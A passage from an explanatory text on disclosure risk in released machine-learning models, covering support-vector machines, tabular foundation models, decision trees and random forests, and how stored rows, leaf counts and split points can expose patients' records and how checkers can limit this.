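Patients with αᵢ = 0 add nothing to the sum, so the program can discard them. The rest are the support vectors. With the radial basis function, φ(x) is infinitely long, so the program cannot save w instead, and the file has to contain the support vectors' inputs.

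An example with five invented patients shows which records a support-vector model keeps in its file. The only input is the number of earlier hospital stays, C is 1, and the kernel multiplies the stay counts of the two patients being compared. The solution is f(x) = 0.286x − 1.571.

| Earlier stays | Readmitted | f(x) | αᵢ | In the file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −1.29 | 0 | no |
| 2 | no | −1.00 | 0.33 | yes |
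| 6 | yes | +0.14 | 1 | yes |
| 8 | no | +0.71 | 1 | yes |
| 9 | yes | +1.00 | 0.33 | yes |

The patient with eight earlier stays and no readmission is an exception to the pattern. The model gets this patient wrong, so the patient receives the largest possible weight. The patient with one earlier stay and no readmission is the most typical of the five, and the program would produce the same model without that record. Support-vector machines tend to store the records of exceptional people, whom the minimum-count rule tends to hide in a table.

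Support-vector models that predict quantities also tend to store the records of people they predict badly, because training ignores people whose predicted value is close to the true one. With more than two categories, scikit-learn trains a separate support-vector classifier for each pair and stores every record that any of these classifiers needs to make predictions.

Support vectors can be ordinary records. When the inputs predict the outcome poorly, the two groups overlap and many ordinary patients fall inside the margin, so the model file may contain most of the training table.

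### The intensive-care example

*Instance based attacks*, a notebook in the documentation of the model-checking toolkit SACRO-ML, demonstrates this on an open dataset of intensive-care patients. It trains a support-vector machine to predict whether a patient died from six variables: age, sex, body mass index, day of admission to intensive care, whether the patient had liver disease, and whether they had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The model uses a radial basis function kernel with γ = 0.01.

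The fitted model contained exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient rows in its training set (55%). The notebook prints the first five stored rows beside the originals, and all the values match.

| Age | Sex (code) | Body mass index | Day of admission (code) | Liver disease | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 39 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 1 | 26 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 67 | 1 | 19 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
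| 87 | 0 | 24 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker needs no special skill to get these rows, since one short command prints them. The file also contains the outcome, although the printed rows leave it out. According to scikit-learn's *SVC* reference page, the library saves each weight multiplied by the patient's class, as αᵢyᵢ, so the sign of the saved weight shows whether the patient died.

The dataset has no names, but Sweeney found Governor Weld's medical records in data that had no names either. Seventy ages, two sexes, 25 values of body mass index and seven days make about 24,500 combinations, so most of the 798 patients probably had a unique combination. Someone who knows that an 87-year-old neighbour went into intensive care on a certain day could look for the matching row and learn about her liver and lungs.

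### Why the usual rules miss it

A checker cannot apply the minimum-count rule to the 441 weights, the constant or the block of numbers in this file, because none of them is a count or an average over a group. The only counts in the file are the numbers of support vectors in each class, which add up to 441, a total large enough to seem safe.

The degrees-of-freedom rule is misleading here. The support-vector model has 441 weights and one constant, so 798 records leave 356 residual degrees of freedom, far more than the ten that checkers usually ask for. It would fail by a wide margin if the checker also counted the 2,646 stored input values as parameters, but people don't usually think of a patient's age as a parameter. A nearest-neighbour model has no fitted coefficients, so it gets the best possible score on this rule even though its file contains every record.

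k-anonymity does apply, because the file contains rows. A data holder could coarsen the ages and other quasi-identifiers until the training table was 5-anonymous, and the model would then store only coarsened values. But the program may keep one member of a group and drop the others. Suppose five patients have identical inputs, and four survived while one died. All five get the same f(x), so the model can be comfortably right about the four survivors and wrong about the fifth. The file then contains a single row from that group, with a sign that means "died". The row still matches five people, so it does not identify the patient, but the weaknesses of k-anonymity with uniform groups and repeated releases remain, and coarser inputs may make the model less accurate.

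### Workarounds that help, and some that don't

A linear kernel really does remove the need for records. If K(xᵢ, x) is the plain product xᵢ·x, then

f(x) = (Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ)·x + b = w·x + b

and w is a list with one number for each input. For the five invented patients, 0.286 and −1.571 are enough to make any prediction, and the four stored rows are redundant.

The software may save the support vectors anyway. An older reference page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.SVC* explains that the library calculates w from the saved weights and support vectors when the user asks for it, so the vectors stay in the file. The library's LinearSVC program gives the user w and b without a list of support vectors, though its results can differ slightly because it penalises errors differently. A researcher can also export only w and b from an SVC model. The checker should look at the file, since the phrase "linear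 support-vector machine" on a request form does not show whether the file contains rows.

A custom kernel can hide training records from a checker. When a researcher supplies a kernel function, scikit-learn leaves the support-vector field empty but keeps a reference to the whole training array. Saving a Python object normally saves whatever it refers to, so a checker who finds that field empty may approve a file that contains every training row.

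Scaling the inputs does not protect the stored records. Support-vector machines work better when all inputs have a similar range, so researchers commonly subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the mean age is 60 and the standard deviation is 16, the 87-year-old's age is stored as 1.6875. But new patients' data needs the same scaling, so the mean and standard deviation must be shared with the model, and anyone who has them can calculate 1.6875 × 16 + 60 = 87. Scaling each input to run from 0 to 1 is slightly worse, because it requires sharing the minimum and maximum, which for age are the ages of the youngest and oldest patients.

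Keeping the model file on a server and allowing only queries stops outsiders from reading the stored rows directly, but they can still infer information about them, as the nearest-neighbour example showed. The SACRO-ML notebook's statement that stored data is "not an issue" with query access is therefore wrong about inference. Support-vector machines have a similar problem when γ is large. Suppose age is the only input and γ is 1. A stored patient then contributes αᵢ at their own age, about 0.37αᵢ one year away and almost nothing three years away. An outsider who queries the model across a range of ages sees a bump or dip at each isolated stored patient. With the notebook's γ of 0.01, the contribution is still 0.37αᵢ ten years away, so the bumps merge and individual patients are much harder to find.

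Outsiders can also copy the model. *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models* describes practical, efficient ways to extract support-vector models through queries, even when the service runs the model under encryption to hide its inner workings. A copy that gives the same answers need not contain the same patient records, but whoever made it can query it without limit and without the hospital noticing. Some services also reveal training records directly, by showing the user the ones that most influenced a prediction.

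### Other models that carry their data

Gaussian processes predict with a similar weighted sum of kernels, Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), but in general no weight is zero, so the standard version stores every training record. They also give an uncertainty for each prediction, which falls near training records. An outsider with query access could use this to locate the records, even without learning their outcomes.

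In a radial-basis network, each unit responds to inputs near a centre. If the researcher uses training records as the centres, the model file contains those records. If the centres are cluster averages, the disclosure risk depends on how many people are in each cluster. Self-organising maps, which represent the data by a grid of typical cases, raise the same question. SACRO-ML lists them with nearest-neighbour models and support-vector classifiers as models for which its simulated attacks are not intended. A checker would learn little from simulating an attack on a file that already contains the records.

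### Tabular foundation models

Since 2022 researchers have developed neural networks, such as TabPFN and TabICL, that make predictions from a table without being trained on it. Their developers train them in advance on millions of simulated tables. A hospital can then give the network a table of past patients with known outcomes, called the context, together with a new patient's inputs, and the network returns a prediction in one pass. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) handles tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns and beat tuned tree-based models on a standard benchmark, so researchers in secure environments have good reason to want it.

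The user still "fits" such a model, but fitting does not change the network's weights. According to Prior Labs' documentation, its service stores a reference to the user's context, not new weights. The weights are the same for every customer and the hospital contributes its table, so in this respect exporting a fitted TabPFN is like exporting a nearest-neighbour model.

According to the source code of AutoGluon, a library that trains and combines models automatically, a fitted TabPFN model in default mode holds a preprocessed copy of the training inputs and outcomes for each member of an internal ensemble, so the saved file may contain the table several times. A low-memory mode keeps the raw table instead. A third mode saves intermediate numbers that the network calculated from the training rows. AutoGluon's developers noticed that this third mode needed only one row of a larger array, but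 saving the model wrote out the whole array, which held an encoded outcome for every training record. They added code to save only the needed row. Comments in the code describe this as a way to avoid unnecessary storage, and a checker would have been unlikely to notice that the file contained the outcomes.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether outsiders can use predictions alone to learn whose records are in the context. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, attacked TabPFN on five public datasets. For each record, they compared the model's behaviour across 128 contexts, half with the record and half without it, then used new answers to judge whether the record was present. The table gives the share of true members that each attack found when it wrongly labelled 1% of non-members as members.

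| What the attacker sees | Can the attacker add records to the context? | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted category only | no | 1.4% |
| Probabilities | no | 9.9% |
| Predicted category only | yes | 29.7% |
| Probabilities | yes | 75.4% |

The first attack is barely better than guessing, which would find 1%. The last two work only if the attacker can insert records into the hospital's table, which is unlikely for a model built once in a secure environment but more plausible for a service that keeps adding new patients. For a published research model, 9.9% is probably the most relevant figure.

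Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) report a much higher risk in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*. They attacked newer versions of TabPFN and TabICL on clinical maternal-health records, using only the models' predictions. For the most vulnerable record, the attack was right almost 100% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Wahdany and colleagues averaged over many records while Alrawajfeh and colleagues looked for the worst case. Data holders have to care about the worst case because they promise confidentiality to each patient.

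The network's weights are a smaller worry so far. Some developers fine-tune these networks on real tables, so the weights could in principle retain records. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) fine-tuned one network on ten tasks, then queried it about each record with a context that listed every possible answer without hinting at the right one. A network that still favoured the true answer was probably drawing on its weights. They found moderate signs of this in eight of the ten tasks, but only after training repeatedly on the same fixed examples. The signs largely vanished under realistic training. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some of these networks reveal which whole datasets their developers trained them on in advance, while others show little or no leakage.

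### What to release instead

For support-vector machines, one remedy is to replace the kernel with an approximation that has a finite list φ(x). For example, the program draws 1,000 random wave functions that do not depend on the patients and calculates each patient's value on each wave. Multiplying two patients' lists together approximately reproduces the radial basis function. The model can then save w as 1,000 numbers and discard the rows. These numbers still depend on individual patients, so the program also adds enough random noise to them to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on any one person's influence. In a 2025 forum thread, *Support Vector Machines*, the computer scientist Jim Smith recommended SafeSVC, SACRO-ML's version of this method, but added that checkers would still need to look for class disclosure.

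Some kernel approximations also store training records. For large datasets, scikit-learn suggests the Nystroem method, which approximates the kernel by comparing each case with a sample of the training records. It saves that sample, so a researcher who chose it to speed up training would still be exporting patients' rows.

A second remedy is to replace records with prototypes, which are averages over many people. The simplest version, the nearest-centroid classifier, stores the average of each class and assigns a new case to the class with the closest average. For the intensive-care data it would store two rows, one for patients who died and one for survivors. A minimum-count rule works again here, because each stored row is an ordinary mean and the checker can ask how many people it averages. The method is less accurate, however, and according to scikit-learn it does badly when the classes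 have irregular shapes or very different spreads. A researcher can use several prototypes per class, each averaging at least ten patients, but every additional prototype makes the groups smaller and brings the model closer to the original table.

Noise can protect the averages too, but on small datasets it may make them useless. On datasets of 748 to 5,404 records, Wahdany and colleagues tested a method that gives the network noisy group averages. At a fairly loose privacy setting, its accuracy, averaged equally over the classes, was 52.3%, while guessing between two classes gets 50%. They report exactly the same score for two quite different methods, which is odd and a reason to treat the figure with caution.

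Their own method did better. They divide the private table among many copies of the network, which then vote on the outcome of each invented record. They add noise to the votes and publish the invented records with the winning outcomes. Each real person can change only one copy's vote. This method scored 71.2% at the same setting, against 76.7% without any protection, and brought the membership attack close to guessing on the dataset they tested. At a strict setting, the score fell to 55.6%.

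Alrawajfeh and colleagues built the protection into the network instead. Their model, PrivTab, limits how much each record can contribute to a fixed-size summary of the table and adds noise to the result. The hospital can then release the summary and delete its copy of the context. Across 33 datasets, PrivTab was more accurate than privately trained logistic regressions and small neural networks at moderate-to-strong privacy settings. The guarantee assumes that each person has one row, which is not true of many hospital tables. The hospital must also protect the means and standard deviations used for scaling.

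The simplest remedy is often to use a different kind of model. A logistic regression on the six intensive-care variables would store seven numbers. Before asking to export anything, the researcher can compare its accuracy with that of the support-vector machine inside the secure environment. If the two are close, there is little reason to release the rows of 441 patients.

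## A single decision tree is a table, and where the likeness ends

The program that trains a decision tree sorts people into groups. The model file holds the conditions that define each group and usually the number of people in it with each outcome, but no training records. A checker could write these conditions and counts out as a frequency table, so the minimum-count rule applies more easily to a tree than to any other kind of model.

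### How a program grows a tree

Friedman, Wolff and Schuster's *Providing k-Anonymity in Data Mining* uses the example of twelve invented borrowers from a mortgage company that wants to predict who is a bad risk.

| Borrower | Gender | Married | Age | Sports car | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony | M | yes | young | yes | good |
| Brian | M | yes | young | no | good |
| Charles | M | yes | young | yes | good |
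| David | M | yes | old | yes | good |
| Edward | M | yes | old | yes | bad |
| Frank | M | no | old | yes | bad |
| Alice | F | no | young | no | good |
| Barbara | F | no | old | yes | good |
| Carol | F | no | young | no | bad |
| Donna | F | yes | young | no | bad |
| Emily | F | yes | young | yes | bad |
| Fiona | F | yes | young | yes | bad |

The program starts with everyone in one group and tries dividing it by each attribute. A common way to score the result is Gini impurity, 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of good and bad risks in a group. It is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 when the group is evenly mixed. Dividing by gender gives six men, four of them good risks, and six women, two of them good risks, so each group scores 0.44. Dividing by any other attribute leaves two evenly mixed groups, so the program chooses gender. It then divides the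 men and the women separately, choosing age for the men and marital status for the women.

According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide, practical programs use this greedy method, taking the best split at each node, which cannot guarantee the best tree overall. If the program stops here, the tree has four leaves, the end nodes that hold the borrowers.

| Leaf | Good risks | Bad risks |
|---|---|---|
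| Men, young | 3 | 0 |
| Men, old | 1 | 2 |
| Women, married | 0 | 3 |
| Women, unmarried | 2 | 1 |

Each borrower is in exactly one leaf, just as each person is in one cell of an ordinary table. Preen and Smith point out that a checker who has the tree and the training data can therefore apply the count rule by counting the people in each leaf.

### A minimum number of people per leaf

Most training software lets the researcher set the minimum number of records in a leaf. In scikit-learn the default is 1. With that setting, the program would keep dividing the twelve borrowers. It would split the older men by marital status, leaving Frank alone in a leaf, and then separate Barbara from the other unmarried women. Anyone who knows that Frank is an older unmarried man could learn from the tree that he is a bad risk. With a minimum of three, the program stops at the four leaves in the table.

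Raising the minimum leaf size does not always reduce accuracy much. Preen and Smith trained decision trees with many combinations of settings on six datasets. Small leaves and deep trees were among the features of the settings most vulnerable to membership inference. On five of the datasets, the most accurate tree used settings that Preen and Smith's rules classed as low risk. On the sixth, avoiding the risky settings reduced the AUC by only 0.0011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

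### k-anonymity for a tree

*k-Anonymous Decision Tree Induction* (Friedman, Schuster and Wolff, 2006) extended k-anonymity from tables to models. It calls the quasi-identifiers public attributes and all other attributes private. It assumes an outsider who has a list of everyone in the training data with their public attributes.

1. The outsider passes each person through the tree, following every branch that the person's public attributes allow, and notes all the leaves and outcomes where that person could end up. Friedman and colleagues call this set the person's span.
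2. The outsider groups together the people who have the same span, because the tree gives no way to tell them apart.
3. The outsider links each group to the private information that the tree holds about its span.

The model is k-anonymous if every group contains at least k people. When all the inputs are public and only the outcome is private, this means every leaf must hold at least k training records or none. The four-leaf tree is therefore 3-anonymous.

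When some inputs are private, a tree can be k-anonymous even if some leaves hold fewer than k people. In another example from Friedman and colleagues, a tree splits six borrowers by whether they own a sports car, then splits the owners by marital status. John, the only married owner, is alone in his leaf. If car ownership is private, an outsider cannot tell whether John or one of the two other married borrowers belongs there, so the tree is still 3-anonymous. But if a neighbour can see the car in his drive, the tree exposes him. A checker who isn't sure what outsiders know is safer requiring at least k people in every leaf.

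To grow a k-anonymous tree, the program ranks every possible split of every current leaf by how much it would improve the predictions. It takes the best split and checks whether any group would fall below k. If so, it rejects that split and tries a coarser version of the attribute, if there is one. It continues until no useful split is left. The program has to keep all the candidates in one list because, when some inputs are private, a split in one branch can change the groups in another.

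Friedman and colleagues tested the method on census records, using 30,162 people to train trees that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and 15,060 others to test them. Always guessing the more common answer would be wrong 24.5% of the time. With eight categorical attributes, the trees had error rates between about 17.4% and 19.5%, both without the k-anonymity constraint and with k set between 10 and 1,500, so the constraint raised the error rate by at most about two percentage points. Making the whole file k-anonymous before training a tree gave an error rate 0.6 points higher on average than building the constraint into the training, and 3 points higher when they used all fourteen attributes. A hospital with 500 patients would probably lose more accuracy than the census trees did, because a minimum of ten patients per leaf would limit its tree to 50 leaves.

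Friedman and colleagues argue that such a tree contains no more information than its equivalent table, since either can be rebuilt from the other. That holds for the four leaves and their counts, but a real tree file can reveal more. Preen and Smith found trees and other models vulnerable to membership inference despite showing none of the structural warning signs, such as small groups.

### Split points that depend on two people

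In an ordinary table, somebody usually chooses the age or income bands before counting, whereas a tree-growing program chooses them from the data. For a numerical attribute, scikit-learn sorts the values in the group, tries the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring values and keeps the one that splits the group best.

Suppose a tree splits a group of 4,000 people at an income of £61,238.50. Even if 2,000 people fall on each side, the threshold depends on only two incomes, because it is the midpoint between the nearest one below and the nearest one above. If a person earning £61,200 knows that her income is the nearest below the threshold, she can calculate that the person just above earns 2 × 61,238.50 − 61,200 = £61,277. The C4.5 program, which Friedman and colleagues also adapted, normally sets its threshold at a value that occurs in the training data, so somebody's exact income may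 appear in the model file.

A split point that reveals someone's income is usually a weaker leak than a leaf with one person in it, because the attacker still has to work out whose income it is. The leak becomes more serious further down the tree, where the path may show that both people at the split are women over 70 from the same district. *Decision Tree Classification with Differential Privacy* (2016), a survey, counts any use of a record's own value as a split point as a breach of privacy.

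A larger minimum leaf size reduces this problem but does not remove it. A binary tree has one fewer split than it has leaves, so a tree trained on 10,000 records can have up to 999 thresholds with a minimum of 10 records per leaf, and up to 99 with a minimum of 100. The minimum also keeps thresholds away from the most extreme values, so none depends on the highest earner's income. But each remaining threshold still depends on two people's values.

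The better remedy is to choose the possible thresholds without looking at the data, for example by allowing income splits only at multiples of £5,000. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) reports that earlier trees designed for privacy often leaked numerical values, and limits the thresholds by grouping values into a histogram. Random thresholds can also work. In boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, *S-BDT* (2023) found that using random splits instead of the best available ones reduced the AUC by 0.008 on the same kind of census data and by 0.004 on a spam dataset. A single tree would probably lose more, since it has no later trees to make up for a badly placed split.

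### Totals in the inner nodes

Tree files often store counts for the inner nodes as well as the leaves. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, note that scikit-learn gives the number of training records with each outcome at every node. If every leaf is large enough, these totals reveal nothing new, because anyone could get them by adding up the leaves. But if a checker removes a small leaf and leaves the totals above it in the file, its counts can be recovered by subtracting the remaining leaves from those totals.

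*k-Anonymous Data Mining*, by Ciriani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, describes a tree that predicts high blood pressure. One node covers 11 women, 2 of whom have the condition. It splits into a leaf for the 9 who work 50 hours a week, 2 of whom have the condition, and a leaf for the 2 who work 35 hours. If the checker deletes only the smaller leaf, a reader can subtract the larger leaf from the node above and learn that the 2 missing women do not have high blood pressure. The checker has to remove both leaves and let the node above them make the prediction. Ciriani and colleagues show that a tree whose file contains only leaf counts is equivalent to a coarsened version of the original table, and leaves that each hold at least k people cannot be combined to isolate fewer.

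Merging small leaves is also better for accuracy than deleting them. Wakabayashi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Security Evaluation of Decision Tree Meets Data Anonymization*, compared the two approaches on census records, treating any leaf with 50 people or fewer as too small. Deleting the small leaves reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 79.0%, while merging each one with its neighbour reduced it only to 85.3%.

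### Leaves where everyone has the same outcome

The four-leaf tree is 3-anonymous, but it still causes class disclosure, because all three married women are bad risks. A leaf like theirs, in which everyone has the same outcome, is called pure. Mixed leaves can also disclose outcomes. David, an older man, knows he is a good risk, so he can conclude from his leaf's counts that Edward and Frank are both bad risks.

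The program tends to produce pure leaves because it chooses its splits to make the groups as uniform as possible. By default, scikit-learn sets no limit on depth and keeps dividing until each leaf is pure or its members have identical inputs. A tree trained this way on thousands of people may have hundreds of pure leaves.

Wakabayashi and colleagues treated decision trees as anonymised tables and tried the standard attacks on such tables. They looked for leaves with one person and for pure leaves in trees seven levels deep, then merged every leaf with 50 people or fewer and looked again. The figures are averages over ten trees.

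| Dataset | Training records | One-person leaves before merging | People in pure leaves before | People in pure leaves after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery applications | 10,368 | 0 | 7,864 | 7,529 |
| Loans | 4,000 | 7 | 3,838 | 3,108 |
| Census | 39,074 | 11 | 1,919 | 552 |

Merging removed every one-person leaf, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on each dataset. But more than three-quarters of the people in the loan data were still in pure leaves.

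Not all of these people suffered a leak in the Census Bureau's sense, because a reader who sees 3,000 similar people with the same outcome can predict the next person's outcome without that person's record. In a pure leaf of three, however, each person's record is a third of the evidence. Larger leaves make class disclosure depend less on any one person's record, but they do not prevent it.

Friedman and colleagues found that pure groups disappeared from their C4.5 trees at k = 75, while their simpler trees needed a much higher k. They also limited how confident an outsider could be about anyone's outcome. With the simpler trees, a limit of 85% made a useful tree impossible, because every way of dividing the whole population produced a group in which more than 85% of people had the same outcome. A tree that predicts well must reveal something about groups, and a data holder has to decide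 how much is acceptable. Deleting the counts and keeping only each leaf's predicted category hides which leaves are pure, but the tree can no longer give probabilities.

### How many datasets fit a tree

An outsider can also try to work out which sets of training records could have produced a given tree. *Reconstruction Attack through Classifier Analysis* (Gambs, Gmati and Hurfin, 2012) follows each branch from the top, narrows the possible values of each attribute at every split, and writes one partly known record for each training record in the leaf. For a pure leaf with three married women, this gives three rows that state gender, marital status and risk but leave age and car ownership open.

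Ferry and colleagues count the complete datasets that fit such a description. In their small example, four records each have three attributes, with six, two and three possible values. Each record could take 36 forms, so there are 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, possible datasets if the outcomes are known. The tree has three leaves. One holds a record that could take 12 forms, another holds a record that could take 8, and the third holds two records that could each take 16. That leaves 12 × 8 × 16 × 16 = 24,576 possible datasets, about 1.5% of the original number.

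That calculation uses only the range of values in each leaf. Someone who knows that scikit-learn places thresholds halfway between neighbouring values can rule out more datasets. In the example, one threshold is 11.5 and the possible values are whole numbers from 10 to 15, so the nearest values on either side must be 11 and 12, or 10 and 13. Applying the same reasoning to the other threshold leaves 8,064 datasets. The outsider could also exclude any dataset for which the greedy program would have chosen a different split.

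Larger leaves generally mean fewer splits, so more datasets fit the tree. Ferry and colleagues found that trees optimized as a whole were often smaller and revealed less about the training data than greedily built trees of the same accuracy.

Gambs and colleagues tested their attack on 200 census records with 14 attributes. They measured the remaining uncertainty on a scale from 0, for a perfect reconstruction, to 1, for complete ignorance. The scores they plotted range from 0.7 to 1, so the tree left most of the uncertainty in place. However, each score is an average over 2,800 attribute values, so a few people could be completely exposed even when the score is high.

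### Two trees and one new borrower

Suppose the mortgage company adds a thirteenth borrower, Grace, who is young and unmarried, and trains its tree again with a minimum of three. The new tree has the same four leaves, but the leaf for unmarried women now has two good risks and two bad ones instead of two good and one bad. Both trees are 3-anonymous, yet anyone who has both and knows that Grace was added between them learns that she is a bad risk. A larger minimum does not prevent this attack, which is called differencing.

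Many people usually join between releases, and a greedy program may choose different splits after a small change in the data, which makes the trees harder to compare. Gambs and colleagues combined the reconstructions from trees trained before and after new records arrived. This reduced the average remaining uncertainty by only 0.01 to 0.02. With 200 records, completely revealing one person's record reduces this average by at most 0.005, so a gain of 0.01 could mean that two people's records were completely revealed. An outsider can also compare trees within a single release if the model contains many of them, as a random forest does.

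## Random forests: how leaves that each hold many people combine to isolate one

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often a hundred, trained on the same records. To make the trees differ, the program considers only a random selection of the attributes at each split. It usually also uses bagging, which trains each tree on a random sample of the records drawn with replacement, so one tree may include a patient three times and another may leave the patient out. Each tree assigns a new patient to a leaf and returns the share of that leaf's training records with each outcome. Most software averages these shares over all the trees, as Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues explain in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025).

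Trusted research environments tend to check a forest the same way they check a single tree. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the SACRO-ML toolkit does this. The environment sets a minimum number of records per leaf in a file that researchers cannot edit, and the toolkit warns anyone who trains a tree or forest with smaller leaves. A forest can meet this minimum in every leaf of every tree and still single people out, because each tree groups the same people differently.

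### Leaf intersections

A leaf intersection is the set of training records that share a leaf in every tree of a forest. For example, 100 patients might fall into ten age bands and ten blood-pressure bands, with exactly one patient in each combination. If one tree splits only by age and another only by blood pressure, each tree has ten leaves of ten patients. Every leaf meets a minimum count of ten, but no two patients share both leaves, so each patient is alone in a leaf intersection. A checker would refuse a researcher's request to publish a table of age band by blood-pressure band, because each of its 100 cells would contain one patient.

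Isolation also happens quickly in larger datasets. Suppose a forest is trained on 10,000 patients and each tree has 20 leaves of 500. If the trees grouped patients independently of one another, a patient would share a leaf with about 500 others in one tree. About 25 of them would also share the patient's leaf in a second tree, and an average of 1.25 would still do so after a third. The chance that none of the 9,999 others matches the patient in all three trees is (1 − 1/8,000)^9,999, or 29%. After four trees, the average number of matches would fall to 0.06, and 94% of patients would be alone in their combination of leaves.

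The trees in a real forest are correlated. If age predicts readmission well, most trees will split on age at similar points, so people who share a leaf in one tree tend to share one in the next. The table shows how many other people, on average, share all of a patient's leaves if each further tree divides the remaining group 20 ways (as independent trees would), four ways or two ways.

| Trees | Divides 20 ways | Divides 4 ways | Divides 2 ways |
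|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 125 | 250 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 31 | 125 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 8 | 63 |
| 7 | under 0.01 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 13 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.12 |

Even if each new tree only halves the group, 13 trees isolate most patients, and scikit-learn's default is 100. This calculation is rough, because later trees may narrow the group less than earlier ones, and two patients with identical inputs fall in the same leaf of every tree. Six yes-or-no inputs allow only 64 combinations, so many patients can share a leaf in every tree. With exact ages, laboratory values and dates, hardly any two rows match, and an ordinary forest will probably isolate nearly everyone.

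### How a checker can count them

A checker who has both the forest and the training data can measure how well the combined leaves isolate patients. The checker records the number of the leaf each patient reaches in every tree. A patient in leaf 4 of the first tree, leaf 11 of the second and leaf 9 of the third gets the list 4-11-9. The checker then counts how many patients have each list. For 10,000 patients and 100 trees, this means a million leaf numbers, which a computer can produce and compare in seconds. An outsider who has only the forest can find the leaves of a person whose details they know, but cannot see who else shares them.

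For models that have no leaves, Preen and Smith suggest counting how many other training records get the same output to some chosen precision. For a forest, this is more lenient than comparing leaf lists. Patients with the same list always get the same output, but patients with different lists can also get the same output by coincidence, so the groups look larger than they are.

Bagging also complicates the simpler check on leaf sizes. The outcome counts in a bagged tree refer to draws rather than people, so a patient drawn three times counts three times. On average, a bagged sample contains only about 63% of the patients, so a leaf whose counts add up to ten typically holds about six different people. Some programs apply the minimum leaf size to different people and others to draws, so a checker needs to find out which.

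### Isolation is not yet disclosure

A patient who is alone in a leaf intersection is not necessarily exposed. Suppose the forest has no bagging and each leaf holds 500 patients. If the isolated patient had been readmitted, the share of readmitted patients in each of that patient's leaves would be higher by 1/500, and so would the average over the 100 trees. The forest might return 0.302 instead of 0.300. Adding trees does not increase this influence, even though it makes the patient's combination of leaves more unusual. An outsider who enters the patient's details learns how often roughly similar people return to hospital, and would have learned almost the same if the patient had never been in the data.

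The minimum leaf size therefore limits how much one person can affect any prediction. With the trees' splits held fixed and no bagging, the limit is 1 divided by the minimum, which is 0.1 for leaves of ten and 0.002 for leaves of 500. Scikit-learn's default of one record per leaf sets no real limit. A fully grown forest without bagging returns the patient's own outcome when somebody enters the patient's details, unless another patient has the same inputs. With bagging, about 63 of 100 trees include the patient and return that outcome, while the rest return the outcomes of neighbours.

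This reasoning applies to single predictions, but not to someone who has the whole file, because they can combine its thousands of exact counts about the same people.

### Exact counts as simultaneous constraints

Suppose one leaf holds a of N patients and a leaf in another tree holds b of them. The number of patients in both leaves is at most the smaller of a and b. It is at least a + b − N, because the two leaves together cannot hold more than N different people. For two leaves of 500 among 10,000 patients, a + b − N is negative, so the overlap could be anything from 0 to 500 and the outsider learns almost nothing.

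The limits are much tighter when the file gives a separate count for each outcome, because N is then the number of patients with that outcome. Suppose 12 of the 10,000 patients had a rare complication. If two trees each have a leaf holding 11 of them, at least 10 are in both leaves. If every tree has a leaf holding all 12, both limits equal 12, however many trees there are. The outsider can then combine the conditions on the paths to those leaves to find narrower and narrower ranges of age, weight and blood pressure that contain all 12 patients.

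If only one patient had the complication, that patient must be in the one leaf of each tree that shows a case. An outsider can collect the conditions on the path to that leaf in every tree, even though each of these leaves may hold 500 people. Bagging leaves the patient out of about 37 trees in 100 but does not hide the path through the others. A checker can prevent this by applying the minimum count to each outcome within a leaf, as for the cells of a table, but this would block most forests that predict rare events. For example, with 40 complications among 10,000 patients and 20 leaves per tree, the average leaf contains two cases.

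Differencing also works inside a single file when one leaf covers everyone in another. If one tree has a leaf for patients over 87, with 11 patients of whom 4 were readmitted, and another has a leaf for patients over 88, with 10 and 3, the only 88-year-old patient was readmitted. Both trees must use all the records, since bagged trees count different samples. Scikit-learn's "extremely randomised trees", which pick their thresholds at random, meet this condition unless the researcher turns bagging on.

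### Rebuilding the training data

Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, use all the counts in a forest at once. They introduce the idea with four records, each with four attributes and an outcome of 0 or 1.

| Record | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
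| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They train two trees on these records without bagging, one that never uses f1 and one that never uses f3. The table below lists the leaves of two such trees. An outsider can see this table but not the records.

| Tree | Conditions for the leaf | Records with outcome 0 | Records with outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f3 = 0, f2 = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | f3 = 0, f2 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
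| 1 | f3 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | f2 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | f2 = 0, f1 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | f2 = 0, f1 = 1, f4 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | f2 = 0, f1 = 1, f4 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The outsider can reason as follows.

1. In tree 1, both records with outcome 0 have f2 = 0 and f3 = 0.
2. Tree 2 separates these two records. One has f1 = 0. The other has f1 = 1 and f4 = 0, so its full record is 1, 0, 0, 0.
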